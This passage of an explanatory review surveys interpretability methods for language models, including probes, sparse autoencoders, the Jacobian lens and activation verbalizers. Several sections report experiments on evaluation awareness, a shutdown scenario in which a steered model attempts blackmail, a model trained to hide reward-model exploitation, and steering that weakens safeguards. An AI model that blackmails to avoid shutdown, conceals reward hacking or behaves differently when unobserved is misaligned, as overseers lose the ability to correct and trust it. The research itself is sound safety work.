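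Beaglehole and colleagues repeat this for every layer. To steer the model, they add each layer's direction to that layer's activations. To detect a concept, they score the activations along the directions from all layers and train a final classifier on the combined scores. They tested this on hallucinations (fluent but false statements), using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

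| Method | Accuracy on HaluEval | Accuracy on FAVA |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines, all layers | 93.8% | 68.4% |
| Logistic probes, all layers | 93.5% | 61.4% |
| Logistic probe, best layer | 92.8% | 57.8% |
| Asking Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2% | 66.9% |

On HaluEval, nearly all of the improvement came from reading the activations, and the choice of method hardly mattered. It mattered more on FAVA, although the margins of error there were about four points. The probes had an advantage over GPT-4o in the comparison, because they were trained on labelled examples from each benchmark and GPT-4o had only a prompt.

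The *Science* study extended the search to 512 concepts in five classes: fears (such as of marriage or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), fondness for places (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). For each concept, the algorithm compared about 100 prompts with the concept and 100 without. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, explain that all such prompts ask for thoughts on a general statement, such as "Money can't buy happiness". For the fear of marriage, the prompts with the concept begin by telling the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The directions may therefore represent the instruction to play a part as much as the fear.

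The team worked with open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, and found that newer and larger ones were easier to steer. According to UC San Diego, the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi, but the researchers could not test it on closed models such as Claude. They also showed that steering can weaken a model's safeguards, so the method could be misused.

Results for Llama-3.1-8B depend heavily on where in the prompt one reads the activation. Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply, and the *Science* study always used one of them. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, for each layer, the token with the highest attention to the instruction.

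| Class | Steered successfully, fixed token | Steered successfully, token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 78.2% |

They then changed the labels. An instruction to be afraid of snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but the original method gave both prompts the label 1. Labeling each prompt with the amount of attention to the instruction instead raised the success rate above 90 per cent, and the full method reached about 95 per cent. Hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer were therefore already present in the model, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

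### Searching by logical shape

Labels limit what a probe can find. If people label statements as true or false, "true" and "what people believe" coincide in every example, so the probe may learn either. For other concepts, such as a model's own preferences, nobody has labels.

In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher writes many such pairs, records the activations, and trains a probe p to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

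loss = (p(statement) + p(negation) − 1)² + min(p(statement), p(negation))²

Suppose that a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.2 to "Paris is not in France". The loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, where 0.1 is how far the two outputs are from summing to 1 and 0.2 is the smaller output. For a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, the first term is zero, but the second raises the loss to 0.25. A probe that detects the word "not" could make both terms zero, so the method first subtracts the average activation of all statements from each statement's activation, and does the same for the negations. Even then, the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", since swapping the two ends leaves a consistent probe equally consistent.

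Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team in an AI safety research programme, treats contrast-consistent search as one case of a general procedure. A researcher lists the relations that a concept must satisfy and searches the model for features that satisfy them. In a network trained to simulate physics, for example, energy should stay constant as a system evolves but differ between systems. In a model that plans, the value of a situation should equal the value of the best available option. A researcher could also look for a model's preferences between gambles by searching for a feature that obeys the axioms of expected utility. When Hänni published the framework, the team had not yet run the new experiments based on it.

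The main objection is that other features can satisfy the same relations. "Most people believe this" also tends to reverse when a statement is negated, as does "the narrator of this text believes this". Hänni acknowledges a similar problem with preferences, because ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity would satisfy the axioms. A model that represents expected profit, for instance, would have a feature that satisfies them even if the model didn't prefer profit. Adding more relations rules out some candidates, but it can't separate two concepts that obey the same ones. Contrast-consistent search found a feature that correlated well with the truth, but checking that correlation required labels. The method is therefore hardest to verify where labels are missing, which is where people need it most.

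### Probes against dictionary features

If a dictionary contains the model's own concepts, a classifier that uses a few of its entries should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* using 113 datasets, on tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or logical entailment. They fitted a logistic probe to the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

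Picking the best dictionary afterwards would have favoured SAEs, so the researchers simulated a practitioner who chooses a method for each dataset by its score on validation examples. They compared practitioners with and without access to SAE classifiers on separate test examples. With plenty of data, the practitioner with access chose an SAE on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result was slightly worse than without access. An extra option can lower the result because the method that scores best on validation examples may not score best on test examples.

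SAEs also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the examples. The researchers then compared a single SAE classifier with an ordinary logistic probe, using deliberately wrong labels or test texts that differed from the training texts, and the SAE again had no overall advantage. One SAE entry, described as "mentions of living rooms", did much worse on French text than on English because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, was 0.99 on English but 0.64 on French.

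Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs when a classifier used each entry's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues made the same change, SAEs won on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent after they let the ordinary probes combine information from several tokens too.

The dictionary did do better on one dataset, which contained sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A single entry responded to ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical. A classifier using only that entry clearly outperformed the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, probably because having one input gave it little capacity to fit the labelling errors. However, the researchers could also find such errors with the ordinary probe.

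Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, ran a narrower test with the more practical aim of detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating it in capitals. An ordinary linear probe achieved an AUC of 0.999 on the test. No single SAE entry could fit even the training examples. About 20 entries together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave research on SAEs a lower priority.

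The dictionary had, however, helped improve the probe. One of the best entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences from the data before training the probe, and thought they might never have noticed this one with linear probes alone. They acknowledge, though, that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by checking which ordinary texts most strongly activated a linear probe.

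Marks, an Anthropic researcher who has developed methods based on SAE features, replied that these experiments do not test the main claims for dictionaries. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, since harmful intent may depend on many of them. In Marks's view, dictionaries are more valuable where no data can isolate the concept. For example, it is hard to collect examples that separate "say what I think is correct" from "say what the human thinks is correct", but a researcher who can read the dictionary's entries could still remove the unwanted one. One participant doubted that this problem would arise often in practice if researchers put enough effort into creating the data.

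Marks's objection applies to classifiers restricted to a few entries, so it does not explain another of DeepMind's results. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation. This probe could use every entry at once, but it scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations, because the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information. These results support Lamsiyah and colleagues' advice to start with a probe when somebody can already name the concept. They do not settle whether better dictionaries could do more, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues consider it reasonable to keep working on them.

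### A probe for evaluation awareness

Safety researchers can name evaluation awareness in advance and have good reason to look for it. A model that represents a situation as a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and its output may not show that it does so. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic notes that such awareness is significant and that the model does not always put it into words.

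Anthropic built a difference-of-means probe for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers generated pairs of prompts that described the same situation, one with a phrase such as "this is a test" and one without, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The probe was "somewhat noisy" and agreed only weakly with a language model trained to describe activations in words. Both methods flagged some of the same conversations, including one in which the model had instructions to slip sponsored products into cooking advice without telling the user. This agreement makes those cases more credible, but the weak overall correlation means at least one method is often wrong.

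The researchers also tested whether such representations affect behaviour. They derived three vectors from other matched prompts: one for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each vector from the activations at every layer while an early version of the model went through simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. They subtracted about as much as they could without producing strange output. As a control, they used vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

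Inhibiting the evaluation-awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Deception and obedience to harmful instructions from the operator increased less, while power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

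The control vectors had weaker or statistically insignificant effects, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the change. But prompts about tests and monitoring may also differ from their counterparts in how suspicious or cautious they make the model, and vectors about trains do not control for that. Part of the increase in misuse could come from removing caution rather than removing the belief that the situation is a test.

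## The view that the concepts a model reasons with are those it is ready to put into words

Researchers have to label the entries of a learned dictionary after training it, and name a concept before training a probe for it. A third approach uses the model's own vocabulary as the list of concepts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They searched for the directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later in the text. They concluded that the model also uses these directions to reason silently, while most of its routine processing bypasses them.

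Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, suggests why this might be so in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it can determine which will be relevant later. If it stores "basketball" in one consistent direction, many later computations can use it, including some that output the word. A direction that makes the model more likely to output "basketball" later should therefore be close to the one that represents the concept.

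### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older method, compares an activation from an intermediate layer with the stored output vectors that the model normally uses only after its last layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This often works in late layers. In early layers, however, the direction for a concept may differ a great deal from the output vector for its name. On one prompt that leads to the answer "red" by way of "Mars", the logit lens found both words in the later layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, so the number gives the depth as a percentage.)

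The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the effect of the remaining layers into account. Let h be an activation at one layer and position t, and let z be the final activation at the same position or a later one. If we change one entry of h slightly, the entries of z change slightly too, and the Jacobian ∂z/∂h is the table of these rates of change. On a single prompt, it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the use that this particular text makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

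J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) over all prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

Each row of W is one token's output vector, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output.

Suppose that activations have two entries and the vocabulary has three words. On one prompt, raising the first entry of h by a small amount ε changes z by (0, −ε), and raising the second entry changes it by (ε, 2ε). On another prompt, the changes are (0, −ε) and (ε, −2ε). The 2ε and −2ε cancel in the average, so J turns any activation (a, b) into (b, −a). For h = (1, 3), this gives (3, −1). Leaving out the rescaling, we get these scores:

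| Word | Output vector | Logit lens score | Lens vector | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| ant | (0, −1) | −3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Tuesday | (0, 1) | 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 |

The logit lens compares (1, 3) with the output vectors and ranks "Tuesday" first. The J-lens compares (3, −1) with the same vectors and ranks "spider" first. The J-lens vectors are the output vectors mapped into this layer's coordinates, so their dot products with h give the J-lens scores directly.

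Researchers can also use lens vectors to swap one concept for another. Here, h is 3 × the spider vector plus 1 × the ant vector. Exchanging the two strengths gives (3, 1), so "ant" scores 3 and "spider" scores 1. In a real model, the swap leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Another method, the tuned lens, learns, for each layer, the map that best predicts the model's final output. On the Mars prompt, it gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, skipping the intermediate step. Nanda's explanation is that such a map learns whatever usually follows from a concept, whereas a tiny change to an activation is too small to set off further inferences. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but swaps along its vectors changed the model's answers most often. It outperformed the other two with as few as ten prompts.

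### The J-space

A model has more tokens than its activations have entries, so the lens vectors can rebuild almost any activation in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. They define the J-space at a layer as the set of all sums of k lens vectors, each scaled by zero or more, where k is usually at most 25. In the example with k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The J-space component of (1, 3) is the nearest point on these rays, (0, 3), and the remainder is (1, 0).

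In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens vectors were active at a time in the middle layers, but they never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explained. They also represented fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were among the top 25 across all layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared once it had read the first few, including those it had not read yet, so the vectors together represented the category. The readings made sense only between about layers 38 and 92. Readings from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers gave the next token.

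The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory about the human brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has five properties of such a workspace. A model should be able to report the J-space's contents, control them on request, reason with them and reuse them for different tasks, but should not need them for routine processing.

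### Report and control

To test whether Sonnet 4.5 could report its concepts, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby". This result is unsurprising because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says.

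The researchers therefore built concept vectors without the lens. They took the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Yet swapping it put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

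To test whether the model could control its internal concepts, the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top reading at several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". The copied sentence showed no trace of either task.

This is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it seems. In the fruit and arithmetic tasks, just mentioning the concept in the prompt worked almost as well as telling the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. But telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence well below the level produced by a mention alone, so instructions have some effect beyond priming.

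The effect of such instructions was largely confined to the J-space. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply on the J-lens. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, responded strongly to real Python but barely responded to the instruction.

### Silent reasoning and reuse

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify a spider without naming it. "Spider" appeared on the J-lens in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

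One objection is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, so that swapping in France also swaps in the answer to a question about its capital. If so, swapping the country and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concept (here, the country) took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier. Nanda accepts this for Claude, but found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

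The researchers again tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For an unspoken country such as China, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediate concepts. The J-space component, now made of 25 lens vectors, explained roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance of the result. In 90 questions, they swapped each part, the J-space component and the remainder, for its counterpart from another concept, such as France. The table compares the results with those for verbal report.

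| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among top five answers | Reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder influences the answer mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. A concept's small J-space component therefore accounts for most of its measured effect on reasoning. As with intervention tests in general, it is unclear whether such swaps also show how the model normally reasons.

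The J-lens also detected longer chains of reasoning. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became the top readings in that order in successive layers. Editing the activations with vectors made without the lens affected the answer at matching depths. In a rhyming couplet, "fight" appeared in the readings before the model began the second line. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it.

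Reuse was less consistent. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At ordinary strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions it uses for them may differ from the lens vectors.

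### Routine processing without the J-space

The clearest evidence for selectivity comes from an experiment with a Spanish passage that never names its language. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

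In another test, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, which required it to keep count of characters. Number words were almost absent from the J-lens, and changing them did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the character count in both cases, but the count entered the J-space only when a question required it.

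The team also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. School mathematics suffered much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

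The researchers cannot predict which tasks need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition.

### Unspoken suspicions

If a model's silent reasoning passes through the J-space, safety researchers could read assessments the model does not write down. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it is an email assistant and discovers that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

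They then removed the lens vectors for 28 tokens related to tests and fiction, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model called the situation a test in 3 per cent of responses, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from none. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test.

Anthropic's earlier steering experiments with Claude Mythos Preview used vectors from unrelated contrasts as a control. In this experiment, the researchers compared the altered model only with the unaltered one. The removed tokens included "fals" and "sham", which may represent a more general doubt about what is true, so removing them may have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested.

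The J-lens also found signs of a hidden goal in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. It found "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The logit lens found neither word, and the J-lens did not find them in a model without this training. The researchers using the J-lens knew which goal to look for, but an auditor usually does not. Nanda expects the J-lens to help generate hypotheses in such investigations, but also expects many false positives and missed concepts.

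Training can also change what enters the J-space. When a user said their pain had gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared in the J-space of a trained assistant model while it was still processing the message. Before assistant training, the same model's J-space showed words such as "pain" and "now" at that point.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

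If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted 10,000 tasks by Haiku 4.5, each at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a target answer to each question using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model only on the answers, not on its actions in the tasks.

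The trained model took two tests without being interrupted. In one, it had to summarise its progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. In the other, hidden instructions told it to deceive users. Higher scores mean more dishonesty.

| Model | Invented bug | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, ethical words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
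| After training, ethical words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the J-space after training. Removing their lens vectors undid most of the improvement on the invented bug without changing the untrained model. The evidence from the other test is less clear, because the same removal also made the untrained model more deceptive and reversed only part of the improvement.

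### Replications and limits

Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, though he is not convinced of every detail about the J-space's structure. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" ranked first on the J-lens at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared on the logit lens only after layer 26. This comparison reproduces the lens reading but not the swaps.

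The division into early, workspace and output layers has less support. The newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's objection that open models analysed with Anthropic's own code show no clear division of this kind. Hoel also objects that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. A model could still use intermediate concepts in the way the swaps suggest, but both objections make it less certain that these concepts occupy a distinct workspace.

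The method can name only concepts with a single token, which is its most obvious limit. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. To get around this, the team built vectors for about 12,700 common words from the model's activations just before each word. Using these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for a composer from Russian to German, which the J-lens vectors for the first parts of the names could not do. However, like the tuned lens, these vectors sometimes skip ahead to the answer.

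A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings and do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They also warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, so a reading with no sign of misbehaviour does not show that a model is safe.

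### Access and experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness means that information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action, while phenomenal consciousness means having experiences. Gurnee and colleagues make claims only about access consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the experiments do not show that Claude can feel anything, and that it is unclear whether any experiment could answer that question.

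In one experiment, removing part of the J-space made the model describe its own "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language. Its description of how a person feels while waiting for bad news changed in the same way. The J-space therefore supports writing about experience in general, and the result is not evidence that the model's accounts of itself are true.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, call the work a landmark in consciousness research. They see clear evidence that information in the J-space is globally available and preliminary signs that the model monitors itself. They also note that, unlike a human, Claude has no body and no lasting memory of conversations, and that its activity runs through the layers in one direction, whereas loops between brain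 regions sustain the human workspace.

They had asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. The Anthropic team responded by feeding the model mixtures of two country names. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about layer 38 they settled close to one country or the other. A measurement made without the lens also showed the effect. The team also took up their suggestion to test whether the J-space helps the model hold back an obvious response. A sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and the model had to name a different country. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers made it fail about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked.

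On Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of information just means that it has entered the workspace. They therefore do not accept that experience would remain a separate question once science had explained access in enough detail. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this.

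## The view that a language model can be trained to describe activations

On this view, researchers should train a language model, called an activation verbalizer, to take an activation as input and describe it in prose, instead of building an inventory of features. Unlike the J-lens's lists of words, sentences can express how concepts relate. Language models write fluent text whether or not it reflects the activation, so much of the research is about distinguishing descriptions based on the activation from guesses.

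### From patching to question answering

The first methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), needed no training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* A researcher takes the activation at the last token of a text and inserts it into a second run of the model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is". If the text was about Paris, the model may complete the prompt with "Paris". The results are sensitive to the length of the inserted activation vector. When Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used SelfIE as a baseline in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they tried five lengths, the largest 50 times the smallest, and kept the best description.

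In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer questions about the original model's activations. This training requires correct answers, but nobody knows what an activation contains. They therefore used conversations in which the assistant follows a known instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, so that a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" has a known answer.

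Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wider mixture of tasks. Their oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. If a placeholder has activation h and the vector to be read is v, they replace h with:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), then v is rescaled to (0, 5) and added to h, giving (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of any length, including differences between two activations. The training data contained Pan and colleagues' questions, yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

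The researchers tested the oracle on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, but it named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method without access to the model's internals did better. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives a definite answer when it is wrong.

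### Rereading the text

A verbalizer could answer correctly without learning anything about the model. It might recover the input text from the activations and answer from that (text inversion), or it might rely on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested both possibilities. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Pan and colleagues' method averaged 64 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. The same model also scored 64 per cent when it received the text and the question but no activations. Correct answers to these questions are therefore not evidence that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input.

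They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. The verbalizers, which had not been trained on the biographies, answered none of the questions correctly. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the verbalizer on the biographies and left the target untrained on them, accuracy was between 12 and 50 per cent, even though a faithful description of the target's activations should have contained none of those facts.

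Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary attributes assigned to fictional people. The input contained only a name, and the facts existed only in the fine-tuned model's weights. Their oracles reached about 14 per cent on open models, compared with about 5 per cent without training, and 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5. Text inversion cannot explain the improvement, so the oracles read some information that is not in the input, though not much.

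### Natural language autoencoders

Training on question answering requires questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the known answers with a reconstruction test. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description takes the place of an SAE's sparse code.

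Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation h takes the place of one token's starting vector. The verbalizer then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ. The two formulas are:

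loss = ‖h − ĥ‖², averaged over activations and descriptions

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and the researchers rescale every h to length 1. If the average squared distance between the activations and h̄ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance.

Starting from plain copies of the target does not work, because the verbalizer has never encountered an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features of the text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They fine-tune the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. After this stage, the NLA typically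 explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance.

The second stage trains both models together. Gradients cannot pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training rewards each one more the lower its reconstruction error. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to reduce its error on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from its earlier way of writing. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

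The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 processors. A finished NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so researchers have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read.

### Why the descriptions need not be true

The loss does not measure whether a description is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "tax law" for every activation about chess and "chess" for every activation about tax law. A reconstructor trained on these descriptions would learn to turn "tax law" into the chess activation, and the loss could be as low as with true descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim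 in a description separately, since a description that mixes true and false claims may still produce an accurate reconstruction.

The warm start makes a swapped code unlikely because training begins with ordinary descriptions. In some early runs without it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text become garbled even as the variance explained rose.

The researchers looked for hidden codes in the finished NLAs by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. These changes would have broken a code based on exact wording or order, but not the code that swapped chess and tax law, since a French translation of "tax law" still means tax law. Ruling out that kind of code requires comparing the descriptions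 with something other than the reconstruction.

### Four case studies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such comparisons while investigating Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, the model had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The steering succeeded in about half of the attempts, and "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings. Some completions were odd, and the edit may have promoted the word "mouse" rather than changed a plan.

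In the second case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one transcript that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before it began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the NLA led the researchers to something they could check without it.

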